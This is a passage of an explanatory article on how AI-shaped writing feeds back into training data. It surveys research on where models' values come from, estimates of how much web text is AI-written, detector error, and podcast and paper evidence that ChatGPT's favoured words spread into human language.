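# Attributing cultural change when AI-shaped writing becomes training data

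## How does AI-shaped writing become training data, and why does that blur who influenced whom?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous body of writing, most of it by people and much of it from the public web. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, hundreds of millions of people have asked such models questions or used them to draft and polish prose. Later models train on some of what those people publish, so influence can run in a loop from models to people and back to models. AI-shaped text is the writing that carries this influence, whether a model wrote it, edited it or only suggested the idea.

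When AI-shaped writing becomes training data, and people and models come to share a moral view, it is hard to tell whether the people got it from the models or the models got it from the people. Answering that requires some idea of how a model comes to have views.

### Where a model's values come from

A model's values here are the moral, political and evaluative leanings in its answers, whether or not the model cares about anything. The model acquires these leanings in two stages of training.

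In pretraining, the first stage, the developer gathers a vast amount of text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive that collects web pages about once a month. The model then practises predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a stretch of text. Each poor prediction leads to a small adjustment of the model's internal numbers. The model picks up opinions at this stage without anyone specifying them, because writing is full of opinion and a model cannot get good at predicting how people's sentences continue without learning how people usually judge things. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a survey of risks that came mostly from the AI company DeepMind, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) give the made-up example of a model that defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children. A model can learn that definition simply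 because it is common in the text, without any developer choosing it. This is why they hold that language models are never "value neutral".

Predicting text also favours whatever is already common. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that it underrepresents rare ways of speaking and reasoning, and shifts towards those used mainly by well-off English speakers in rich countries.

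In post-training, the developer trains the pretrained model further on material it has chosen. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer supplies instructions with good sample responses, and training makes those responses more probable. Preference optimisation generally follows. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which one people preferred, and trains the model towards the preferred kind. One common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate program to predict people's ratings and then trains the language model to score well with it. Developers can be open about their aims, as Anthropic is in *Claude’s Constitution*, a long public statement of the values it intends for its Claude models, which it describes as crucial to their training.

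*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) traced how models' values change during post-training. The study took four pretrained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and tested each one repeatedly during training with 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers early and sometimes by a lot. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on another dataset, Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15. So two developers can start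 from the same pretrained model and produce models with different values just by choosing different training examples.

Preference optimisation had less effect, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the standard datasets, where the preferred and rejected responses tend to take much the same stance. But under one algorithm, the probability of a supportive answer on climate change still rose by 0.27.

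The training method also matters, even when the examples stay the same. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built training sets from survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, then counted how often the trained model gave each group's answer. A model that matched the proportions in a 70% Democratic training set would give the Democratic answer 70% of the time (ignoring answers that match neither group). On questions that the training set covered, all five sequences of training methods exaggerated the larger group's share, some of them much more than others. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers were close to the proportions in the data.

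The contribution of pretraining is harder to determine. Bhatia and colleagues say that values may also enter at that stage, and leave separating the two to future work. Sourati and colleagues, following earlier research, make the stronger claim that next-token prediction remains the main driver of a model's behaviour even after post-training. That is hard to reconcile with a model whose answers on immigration shift by more than a third of the scale early in fine-tuning. Still, text in the style of ordinary documents can shift a model's values. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic reported training on model-written documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The model's conduct in tests moved closer to what the company intended, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But Anthropic designed those documents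 for this purpose, and a moral framing scattered thinly across the web may well have much less effect.

### Once round the loop

The idea that training and culture might influence each other is older than ChatGPT. In a survey finished in the summer of 2021, Weidinger and colleagues gave it one sentence in a passage on how models could make public discourse more uniform. They thought it "possible to envisage feedback loops" in which models perpetuate certain norms, people adopt those norms in their own language, and the norms then become more prominent in the data for future models. They cited a 2016 work by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. They classed the wider problem, models that treat some people's norms as everyone's, as an observed risk, but presented the loop only as a possibility.

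In the same pages, Weidinger and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that a model trained only once would keep reflecting the norms of the time when it was trained. They therefore recommend continually updating models with newer and broader data, but training on newer data is also how AI-shaped writing can influence later models.

Suppose many people ask a popular model whether a grown daughter has to look after an elderly father who treated her badly. People have written about this in terms of duty, forgiveness, or why her brothers aren't helping. The model's answers tend to focus on boundaries, meaning how much she can give without harming herself. This tendency comes partly from pretraining, because plenty of people already wrote that way, and partly from post-training, because the raters liked such answers.

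One such daughter reads the model's answer and finds it helpful. Months later, she tells a stranger on a forum that the real question is where his boundaries are. She writes the reply in her own words, without the model open. A student who got a similar answer builds an ethics essay around it and posts it on a blog. A newspaper columnist who has never used the model reads the blog and borrows the idea.

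Then a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of the pages it finds, picks up the forum thread, the blog and the column. The next developer's filters remove spam and duplicates but keep these pages, which are fluent, on topic and written by people. The new model's pretraining data mentions boundaries alongside questions about ageing parents more often than the old model's did, and training shifts its predictions to match. Nothing in the data distinguishes this pattern from any other in how people discuss their families, so the model learns it as ordinary human opinion. When the next daughter asks her question, the new model's answer emphasizes boundaries a little more than the old model's did.

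*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) emphasizes selection. People choose which drafts to publish, and ranking, moderation and data-cleaning systems then determine which of those stay visible, so the next model learns from a skewed sample of what people and models wrote. Models can also influence later models without going through the web. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out that the people who label training data may hand the work to a model, or pick up habits from the models they use. In that case the old model's leanings reach the new one through post-training. Kolt and colleagues compare the loop to house-price algorithms. Those algorithms' predictions affect the prices buyers and sellers agree on, so a forecast can come true partly because it was published, and the agreed prices then go into the next round of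 predictions.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model of writers who share one language model to distinguish two cases. If the language model stays fixed, only the writers adapt. If its developer keeps updating it from what the writers produce, each side adapts to the other, and it becomes difficult to tell who influenced whom.

### Three kinds of AI-shaped text

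The pages a crawler collects vary in how much a model shaped them. AI-generated text is written entirely by a language model, such as a product description published without edits. AI-edited text is drafted by a person and revised by a model, or the reverse. Model-influenced human writing is text that a person composed unaided, but using words or views that came from models. The daughter's forum reply is model-influenced human writing, and so, indirectly, is the column.

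*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared models' edits with people's edits of the same texts and found that the models significantly altered the meaning. Someone who asks for a light polish may therefore publish, under their own name, a claim that differs from the one they wrote.

But model-influenced human writing makes it hardest to work out who influenced whom, because a person did write it. The daughter means what she wrote, and software that looks for machine text has no reason to flag her reply. A watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output) is lost when someone reads that output and later writes in their own words. A developer who stripped every AI-generated and AI-edited page from a training set would leave her reply in, and would be right to count it as a person's opinion, but the page has no record of the model's earlier influence on her.

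To detect this sort of influence, researchers have to look where copying is hard. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, note that a word ChatGPT favours can get into a written text by copy and paste without entering the writer's own vocabulary. They turned to podcasts because unscripted speech leaves little room for that. Even then, they had to argue from changes in word frequency across more than 800,000 episodes, because it's impossible to tell from a single "delve" where the speaker got the word.

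### Two descriptions of the same essay

Go back to the student's essay, and suppose that essays like it became much more common over five years.

One description is that the model changed the culture. On this account, people used to discuss ageing parents in terms of duty, then a system whose answers favoured boundaries reached a very large number of them, and now they discuss boundaries. Yakura and colleagues describe their findings similarly, writing that machines that learned from human data "now feed their own traits back into human language".

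The rival view is that the model mirrors the culture. On this view, talk of boundaries came from human writing, in self-help books and advice columns, and was spreading anyway when the model learned it. Weidinger and colleagues lend this view some support when they explain that developers optimise language models to mirror language as accurately as possible.

The essay supports both views. Someone who thinks the model changed the culture can treat it as an effect, since a person is repeating the model's framing, while someone who thinks the model mirrors the culture can treat it as a source, since a person holds the opinion that the next model will reflect. Both readings can be correct. Sourati and colleagues hold that models mirror the dominant patterns in their training data and that those patterns then return to human discourse with added force.

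Counting essays doesn't settle the matter either. Talk of boundaries would become more common if the model pushed people that way, and also if people were heading that way and the model kept up with them. The same trouble affects a standard check on model values, which compares a model's answers with opinion polls. A close match may mean that the developer made the model resemble the public, or that the public has come to resemble the model. What the two camps really disagree about is what people would have written if the model had not favoured that framing, and no crawler can collect those pages. (Whether it makes sense to call either side the cause, once each is shaping the other, is a further puzzle.)

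Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the claim that models mirror culture. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), reviewing earlier studies, reports that training data does not explain why models overuse words such as "delve", and that the pattern is consistent with an origin in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu and colleagues' finding that models exaggerate majorities also counts against the claim. These distortions give a model something of its own to pass on, though this doesn't show that anyone adopted it. The model may still reflect human taste, since the raters who gave the feedback were people, but it would be odd to treat a limited group following a company's instructions as the culture.

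The answer matters to anyone who wants to judge the people who choose a model's values by the results of those choices. Anthropic accepts that Claude "could have an outsized effect on society" by nudging people towards its own views, because it talks with so many of them at once. Suppose a developer had deliberately rewarded the boundaries framing, and twenty years later fewer adult children were looking after their parents. Critics would want to blame the developer, and some daughters might want to thank it. Both would first need to know how much of the change would have happened without the model.

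## How much of the web is written or edited by AI?

How much models can influence people and later models depends partly on how much of the web they write or edit. Recent estimates range from 10% to about half. The estimates differ mostly because the studies count different things, though some of the difference remains unexplained.

The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), used 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, the earliest from January 2019. After adjusting for detection software's errors, the team estimated that about 24% of pages with a fair amount of text contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The figure for English-only pages was 32.8%.

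Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled the same archive for their Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* and got a much lower figure. They found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on 10% of English pages in July 2026, but on over a third of the pages published after ChatGPT's release.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on the first copies of English-language sites saved by the Internet Archive, a library of web pages. By mid-2025, the detector classed about 35% of these new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

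The highest estimate comes from Graphite, a marketing firm. According to Visokay and colleagues, Graphite found that nearly half of new English articles are primarily AI-generated, and that this share hardly changed between early 2025 and early 2026. *The web is still mostly written by humans, study finds*, a short news summary from Briefly, covers an earlier round of the research, in which Graphite ran a detector called Surfer on articles and listicles.

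| Study | Sample | Detector | Unit | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, from Common Crawl | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars on English and bilingual pages; corrected for error | A page with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | 24% of all such pages; 32.8% of English-only pages |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl, 10,000 per crawl | Open Pangram; not corrected | A page | July 2026 | 10% of all pages; 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release |
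| Dolezal and colleagues | English sites newly saved by the Internet Archive | Pangram v3; not corrected | One page per site, judged by its longest paragraph | Mid-2025 | About 35% of new sites |
| Graphite | New English articles from Common Crawl | Surfer, in the earlier round | An article | Early 2025 to early 2026 | About half |

At least for text, these figures are all far below the forecast, often attributed to the EU police agency Europol, that 90% of online content would be synthetic by 2026.

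### Old pages and new pages

The web still holds many pages from before 2022, and language models wrote hardly any of them. The AI share of all pages online at a given date (the stock share) therefore lags behind the AI share of newly published pages (the new-page share).

Estimates of 10% and 35% can both be right. If 35% of recent pages contain AI text and older pages contain none, the share across all pages will be 10% when recent pages make up about 29% of the total (10/35).

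The 29% estimate depends on the 35% figure being accurate. According to the methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only about 10 to 15% of the pages in each sample had a publication date in their code, and these pages are not a random subset of the web. News sites and blogs probably date their pages more often than local business sites do. If the true AI share among all recent pages were 20%, recent pages would have to make up half of the stock.

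Pew Research Center notes that its 35% is in line with the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues found. But Pew averaged over everything dated between December 2022 and July 2026, including the early months when few people were publishing AI text, while Dolezal and colleagues measured sites that were new in the first half of 2025. The share among the newest pages in 2026 was therefore probably higher than 35%, which would bring it closer to Graphite's figure of half.

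Dolezal and colleagues took only one page from each site in the Internet Archive sample, so a content farm with a million pages counts the same as a personal blog. The sample therefore measures the share of new sites that use AI, but the share of new pages could be quite different.

### What detectors get wrong

A web page rarely records who or what wrote it, so all four estimates rely on detectors. Open Pangram is a small language model that the company Pangram trained on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. Binoculars, which doesn't learn from labelled examples, uses a pair of language models to measure how predictable a text is, because machine text tends to be unusually predictable.

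A detector can miss AI text, and it can flag human text by mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of AI text it catches, and its specificity is the share of human text it correctly passes. The flagged pages are then a mixture of AI pages it caught and human pages it got wrong:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

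The same share of flagged pages can imply different true shares, depending on the detector's sensitivity. Suppose, for example, that a detector flags 10% of pages and has a specificity of 0.99. With a sensitivity of 0.90, the true share is 0.09/0.89, or about 10%, because false positives and missed pages nearly cancel out. With a sensitivity of 0.40, it is 0.09/0.39, or about 23%.

Visokay and colleagues estimated specificity by running their detectors on 30 crawls from before 2022. They assumed those crawls contained almost no AI text, which would make nearly every flag a mistake. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages, a specificity of about 0.955, while Binoculars flagged 3.0%. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages. Its mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates were triggering it. To check that the flags were mistakes, the team ran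 Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which Open Pangram had flagged.

Measuring a detector's sensitivity requires text known to come from a model. On RAID, a test collection consisting mostly of output from 2023-era models, Open Pangram caught 72% of the AI-generated English text and Binoculars caught 73%. On essays and scientific texts that people had co-written with a model, Open Pangram caught 94% and Binoculars caught 34%. Both detectors did badly outside English, where Open Pangram caught 36%.

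The team's statistical model applies the formula's reasoning to many small groups of pages, sorted by language, length, type of web address and number of links. It also allows each detector's error rates to change once, after 2021. The estimate is 23.6%, with a 95% interval from 22.9 to 24.4%.

That interval makes the figure look more certain than it is. Changing the model's details moved the estimate only between 22.3 and 24.2%, as long as the error rates could change once and the AI share could vary over time. But in a small pilot, the team let specificity drift gradually, and this version fitted the data about as well. Its final estimate ranged from 9 to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. A detector may flag more pages because there is more AI text or because it is wrongly flagging more human text, and counts of flagged pages can't separate the two. Visokay and colleagues therefore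 present the level as conditional on specificity having changed only once.

The correction also leaves some error. The estimated AI share for 2019 is 0.8 to 4.9%, depending on how well linked the sites were, although the team assumes that hardly any AI text was online then. This error affects the estimated rise of 21.7 percentage points since December 2021 less than it affects the estimated level, because subtracting one level from the other cancels any error that is the same size in both.

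Three of the four estimates also depend on detectors from one company, Pangram. It gave research credits to two of the teams, and both say it had no part in their decisions. Pew Research Center compared Open Pangram with a commercial Pangram detector on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96% of them. Much of that agreement is expected, because people wrote most of the pages and any two cautious detectors would agree on most of those. After correcting for chance agreement, the score was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

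Binoculars was meant to provide a more independent check, but in the most recent crawls it flagged only 8 to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. Visokay and colleagues take this to mean that Binoculars misses most of the AI text on real web pages. Dolezal and colleagues offer some support: Binoculars caught all of their AI test texts, but only 89% when they embedded the same texts in web-page code. That drop is too small for web code alone to explain the gap between the two detectors.

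### Why two studies of English pages differ threefold

The gap between 10% and 32.8% is the most puzzling because both figures describe the stock of English pages in Common Crawl, both rely mainly on Open Pangram, and the crawls are only a month apart.

Correcting the Pew figure for detector error raises it only from 10% to about 13%. This correction uses the 72% sensitivity from RAID and a specificity of about 0.99, which is suggested by Open Pangram flagging about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT. For the corrected figure to reach 32.8%, the detector would have to catch only 28% of the AI text, far below its results on any of the English test sets.

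Each team's choice of pages matters much more. Visokay and colleagues used software to remove menus and other text outside the main content, then kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. Across all languages, 42% of the captured pages were shorter than that. Pew lists no minimum length in its methodology. Leaving out nearly empty pages raises the AI share because they contain little text that a model could have written. Even among the pages that remain, AI text is about twice as common on pages of 300 words or more (30.2%) as on pages of under 150 words (15.2%).

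Visokay and colleagues also estimated that their detector would flag roughly 13 to 19% of pages if they counted every English page and did not strip anything out. These changes account for 14 to 20 of the 23 points separating the two studies, or about 60 to 87% of the gap. The other 3 to 9 points remain because Pew's 10% is below this range, although they write that the range "brackets" it.

The detector's threshold may explain part of the remaining gap. Open Pangram gives each page a score between 0 and 1, and researchers decide what score counts as AI. Pew chose 0.2 to match the results of Pangram's commercial detector. Visokay and colleagues chose the score at which the detector would wrongly flag 1% of the human text in a test collection. Pew's threshold may have been stricter in practice, since Open Pangram flagged about 1% of the old English-language pages in Pew's sample, but at least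 2.5% in each of the other team's six groups of sites. However, the teams also gave the detector different versions of the page text, and Pew's sample included shorter pages. Neither study tested these choices separately, so the last few points are still unexplained.

### A flat share of new pages and a rising total

Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has stopped rising. This seems to conflict with estimates by Visokay and colleagues that the AI share of all existing web content grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

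The stock share keeps rising as long as new pages contain more AI text than the pages already online. Suppose new pages replace a fifth of the stock every year, and 10% of new pages are AI in the first year, 40% in the second and 50% in every year after that. The stock share would be 2% after one year, 9.6% after two, 17.7% after three and 24.1% after four. It grows by an average of 4.8 points a year in the first two years and 7.3 in the next two. Growth is faster in the second period, even though the new-page share stays at 50%, because the first period includes a year when few new pages were AI.

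These invented numbers come fairly close to the measured ones, so a flat new-page share could explain much of the acceleration between the two periods. It can't explain growth that keeps speeding up after the new-page share flattens, unless pages are also being replaced faster. In the example, growth slows from 8.1 points in the third year to 6.5 in the fourth, and it would keep slowing as the stock share approached 50%.

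The two averages from Visokay and colleagues do not show whether growth was slowing by 2026, but the raw Pew counts suggest that it wasn't. The share of .com pages that Bestvater and colleagues flagged rose by 1.7 points between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, then by 3.9 points over the next year. The yearly increase would be unlikely to double like that if the AI share of new pages had stayed flat.

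The English figure is also hard to square with the Pew figures. If half of new pages contain AI text and older pages contain none, then for 32.8% of all English pages in the larger study to contain it, about two-thirds of those pages must have been created since ChatGPT's release. The Pew figures suggested about 29%, though for a broader set of pages.

Several things could explain the difference. People may be using models to rewrite old pages, which would raise AI's share of all existing pages without adding new articles. AI text may also be spreading through shop and small-business pages that Graphite wouldn't count as articles. Growth on bilingual pages jumped from 2.7 to 9.2 points a year, and a study of English articles could easily miss much of that. Detectors may also be making more mistakes on recent human text. The studies don't show how much each contributes, but a flat AI share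 among new pages probably explains only part of the acceleration.

### Where the AI text is

Most of the growth has been on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites with more links from other well-linked sites. The top tier contains platforms and institutions such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages in the top tier contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom tier.

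The two lowest tiers together hold 99% of sites and 70.5% of pages, and they account for 78.8% of the rise in AI text since December 2021. They include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. Owners of such businesses may well be glad to have a model write their "About us" page.

Newspapers seem to follow a similar pattern. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. It detected AI use in roughly 9% of them, mostly at small local outlets.

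The type of web address makes an even bigger difference. The share was 29.5% for .com pages and 14.6% for .org, but only 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov. Part of the gap arises because .com pages are more often in English and on less central sites. After the team adjusted for language, length and links, .com was still at 26.4%, against 7.0% for .edu and 7.5% for .gov. (The adjusted .edu and .gov figures lean heavily on the model's predictions, because those sites have few pages of some kinds.)

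The levels in the Pew data are lower, but the order is the same. In 2026, Bestvater and colleagues flagged about 9% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and around 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The .gov figure is imprecise because the sample had only 669 pages, of which the detector flagged about five.

AI text is also more common in English. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 17.0% for pages with no English and 20.2% for pages that mix English with another language. The 17.0% figure is uncertain because more than half of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages for which the team had no test data, and reasonable changes to the model produced estimates from 13.3% to 18.4%. The English share was still higher in every version.

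All of these percentages count every page equally, however many people read it. AI text is concentrated on poorly linked sites, so someone who browses by following links will probably see it on fewer than one page in four. Crawlers also collect pages that hardly anyone visits, but developers filter crawled text before training on it, so the AI share of training data may be quite different.

Dolezal and colleagues found that new sites classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites. Their average score for positive sentiment was also about twice as high, at 0.70 against 0.34. In months with more AI text, the whole web sample was more uniform and more positive, but the team found no significant rise in factual errors. The difference in tone may be partly due to the kinds of site that use AI. A roofing contractor's website, for example,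 was likely to be upbeat before ChatGPT too.

### What no detector measures

A working detector would classify the daughter's forum reply as human-written, and the reply would be hard to find in the web studies' data. Common Crawl can't reach pages behind a login, and it lacks much of social media. When it captures a forum thread, Visokay and colleagues score the whole thread as one document, so the score doesn't isolate any one person's contribution.

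Their 24% therefore covers AI-generated and AI-edited text but leaves out human writing influenced by models, which could account for a lot or a little of the other 76%. Counting features of style doesn't show how much. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes roughly doubled between early 2023 and 2026, from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. Sentences like "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled but are still rare. Models wrote some of those sentences, and people who had read a lot of model output may have written others.

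If people pick up these habits, detectors may mistake more of their writing for AI text. Specificity would then fall gradually as the habits spread, whereas the 24% estimate assumes it changed only once.

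## How far have models changed what people write and say themselves?

Detectors can't count what people write unaided after reading a lot of model output, so researchers look for the models' influence in people's vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT heavily overused certain words, most famously "delve". If people start using those words more in their own sentences, they probably got some of them from the model.

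That test works better on unscripted talk than on writing, where people can paste in a word they never use themselves.

In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) studied 14,262 papers from CHI, a large annual conference on how people use computers. They found that "underscore" rose from 0.12 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 1.23 in 2026. In podcasts, though, Yakura and colleagues found that the word became less common in the 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Podcasters and CHI authors are different people, but a tenfold rise in writing alongside a fall in speech suggests that many of the written uses came straight from a model.

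### Podcasts with and without ChatGPT

The 2026 version of the podcast study began with 1.4 million English-language episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. Software checked ten minutes from the middle of each episode for at least two people taking turns speaking. A second program, which the team trained on human ratings of how scripted a recording sounded, then removed episodes that seemed rehearsed. That left 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours of talk.

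Yakura and colleagues had GPT models revise scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, then compared the two versions to find the words ChatGPT favours, among which "delve" ranked first.

The harder problem is working out how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed. The team estimated this with a synthetic control, a method researchers have used to judge policies such as California's tobacco programme. Policy researchers compare the state that adopted a policy with a weighted mix of other states that had followed the same trend beforehand. The podcast study compares "delve" with a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

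For "delve", the team first set aside the 20 words closest to it in meaning, because a word like "explore" might lose ground as "delve" gains. It also dropped words that ChatGPT clearly overuses or underuses. From the rest, it picked the 100 words whose monthly use had most resembled that of "delve" over the six years before the release. It then combined them:

expected use of "delve" in a month = w₁ × use of word 1 + … + w₁₀₀ × use of word 100

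Here "use" is the share of that month's episodes containing the word, on a log scale. The weights (w₁ to w₁₀₀) can't be negative and must add up to 1, and the team chose the ones that best reproduced the use of "delve" before November 2022. Applying the same weights to later months gives an estimate of the use of "delve" without ChatGPT.

Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% above that estimate in science and technology podcasts, with a 95% interval from 22 to 63%. The team ran the same procedure on each of the 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had favoured that word instead, and none departed as sharply from its expected path. "Delve" was also up by about 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts, though the education result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. It was up by only 9% in a sample drawn from all categories, and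 slightly down in sports podcasts.

The pattern went beyond one word. The team tested 3,535 words and looked most closely at the 36 that ChatGPT favours most. Compared with their synthetic controls, 28 of these rose, 13 of them clearly, and eight fell, two of them clearly. The typical word in this group peaked at about 50% above its expected level. The effect was less than half as strong across the top 10% of words as in the top 1%, as would be expected if ChatGPT's preferences were behind it. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech.

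The method assumes that ChatGPT didn't change how often people use the comparison words. The 44% is too low if ChatGPT made those words more common, and too high if it made them less common. Yakura and colleagues can't rule this out, but it wouldn't explain why the words ChatGPT favours became more common relative to those it uses at a normal rate.

### Picking up a word in one sitting

Podcast data can't show where any one speaker got a word, so the team also ran an experiment with 496 people. Each played a picture game with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The chatbot described one of six pictures, and the player had to pick it out and then describe it aloud. Without telling the players, the team had instructed the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each player. The chatbot used each chosen word four times over 12 rounds.

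After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud for an imagined future player, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When later asked which of the two words they preferred, they chose the chatbot's in 63% of cases. Only 15 of the 496 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

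Because of the random draw, the players' existing habits can't explain the gap. But three minutes is a short delay, and the players were still describing pictures for the same game, in which "mug" had just worked well. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that a single session can show only an early sign of a lasting habit.

Earlier studies found effects about as large when people talk with each other. AI's influence differs in scale, because hundreds of millions of people now talk with a handful of models. People who use the same model are all pushed toward the same habits, rather than toward habits that vary from one circle of friends to the next.

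### The rise and fall of "delve"

"Delve" is the best-documented case of a word passing from models to people. Models' preference for it seems to have arisen in post-training. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) cites an argument by Tom Juzek and Zina Ward that this sort of overuse comes from training on human feedback. Juzek co-wrote both papers, so the citation isn't independent support. The evidence is indirect because OpenAI has not published the details of its post-training.

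When GPT-3.5 revised abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" rose about 380-fold. That model dominated the market for roughly 18 months. In CHI papers, "delve" went from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024. Kosch and colleagues found nearly the same rate, 0.59, in papers that never mention language models, so authors quoting or discussing chatbots can't account for the rise.

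Then "delve" became a well-known sign of ChatGPT, and its use in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024. In the last six months of the data, which end in April 2026, it was 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the sample from all categories, though the interval for the latter runs from 7 to 57%. In CHI papers, it had dropped to 0.06 by 2026. Anderson and colleagues found the start of a similar decline in PubMed, a database of medical research, where "delve" fell from about 22 uses per million words of abstracts in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025.

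The models' use of "delve" changed too. The 380-fold increase shrank to about 100-fold with GPT-4 Turbo and 40-fold with GPT-4o, and GPT-5 uses the word slightly less than the human authors did. So people may have begun to avoid the word, or they may have encountered it less often. The timing suggests that avoidance played a part, because "delve" began to decline in speech around the time GPT-4o became the free model, and GPT-4o still overused it heavily.

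Other words have lasted longer. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their expected levels in podcasts, although GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the words ChatGPT used to overuse. In CHI papers, by contrast, "showcase" spiked in 2024 and then fell back. One possible reason is that authors who let a model polish their prose pick up new habits with each new model, while speakers keep the habits they have already formed. But the two groups differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

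### Did models start the change or speed it up?

Anderson and colleagues looked for the same shift in a smaller collection of 22 million words from 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology. They took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast before and after 2022. Of 34 words that earlier work had linked to AI, 20 appeared in the recordings, and these became about 23% more common on average. The 87 synonyms used for comparison hardly changed in frequency.

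Yet Anderson and colleagues don't conclude that ChatGPT caused the rise. Many of these words were already becoming more common before 2022, and they may have been about to take off anyway, as "touch base" and "dude" once did. On this reading, models overuse words that are already spreading, and so amplify a change that people began. They also point out that some results don't fit a simple account of ChatGPT's influence. "Realm", a well-known ChatGPT word, became 18% less common, and "align" may have risen only because people were talking about aligning AI with human values. The increase in "delve" wasn't statistically significant. Most importantly, they couldn't tell what would have happened without ChatGPT.

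The two podcast studies' results for "delve" are closer than they seem. The word rose by 47% in the smaller study and 44% in the larger one, although one counts uses and the other counts episodes. But the smaller study contained only about 30 uses of "delve" from before 2022 and 50 from after, too few to rule out chance. The increase there is also small in everyday terms, at about one extra "delve" in every 700,000 words of conversation.

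The synthetic control deals with much of the objection about earlier trends. If "delve" was already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so was the mix of comparison words, and the 44% includes only the rise in "delve" beyond the rise in that mix.

Yakura and colleagues also tested 28 false release dates for ChatGPT, each early enough that the 18 months after it ended before the real release. On average, use of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most did not change pace at any of these dates. It sped up only once the period under study reached the real release. Ordinary fashion could explain a word or two speeding up at that moment, but it would be a strange coincidence for so many unrelated words to do so together when all they had in common was that ChatGPT overuses them.

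A weaker version of the amplifier view could still be true. ChatGPT may have favoured some of these words because they were already becoming fashionable, and a synthetic control can't show where a fashion began. But if podcasters say "delve" 44% more than they would have without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT caused that extra use, even if people had started the trend.

Other features of language fit the amplifier view better. The average word in CHI papers stayed at around 5.2 characters from 1982 to 2020, then reached 5.4 in 2023 and 5.8 in 2026. ChatGPT could not have affected CHI papers before 2024, so it didn't start the rise, but most of the rise came after 2023. Kosch and colleagues conclude that language models accelerated a change that was already under way. That's reasonable, but CHI also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021 and has grown enormously since, so the models may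 not have caused all of the acceleration.

### News writing in 34 languages

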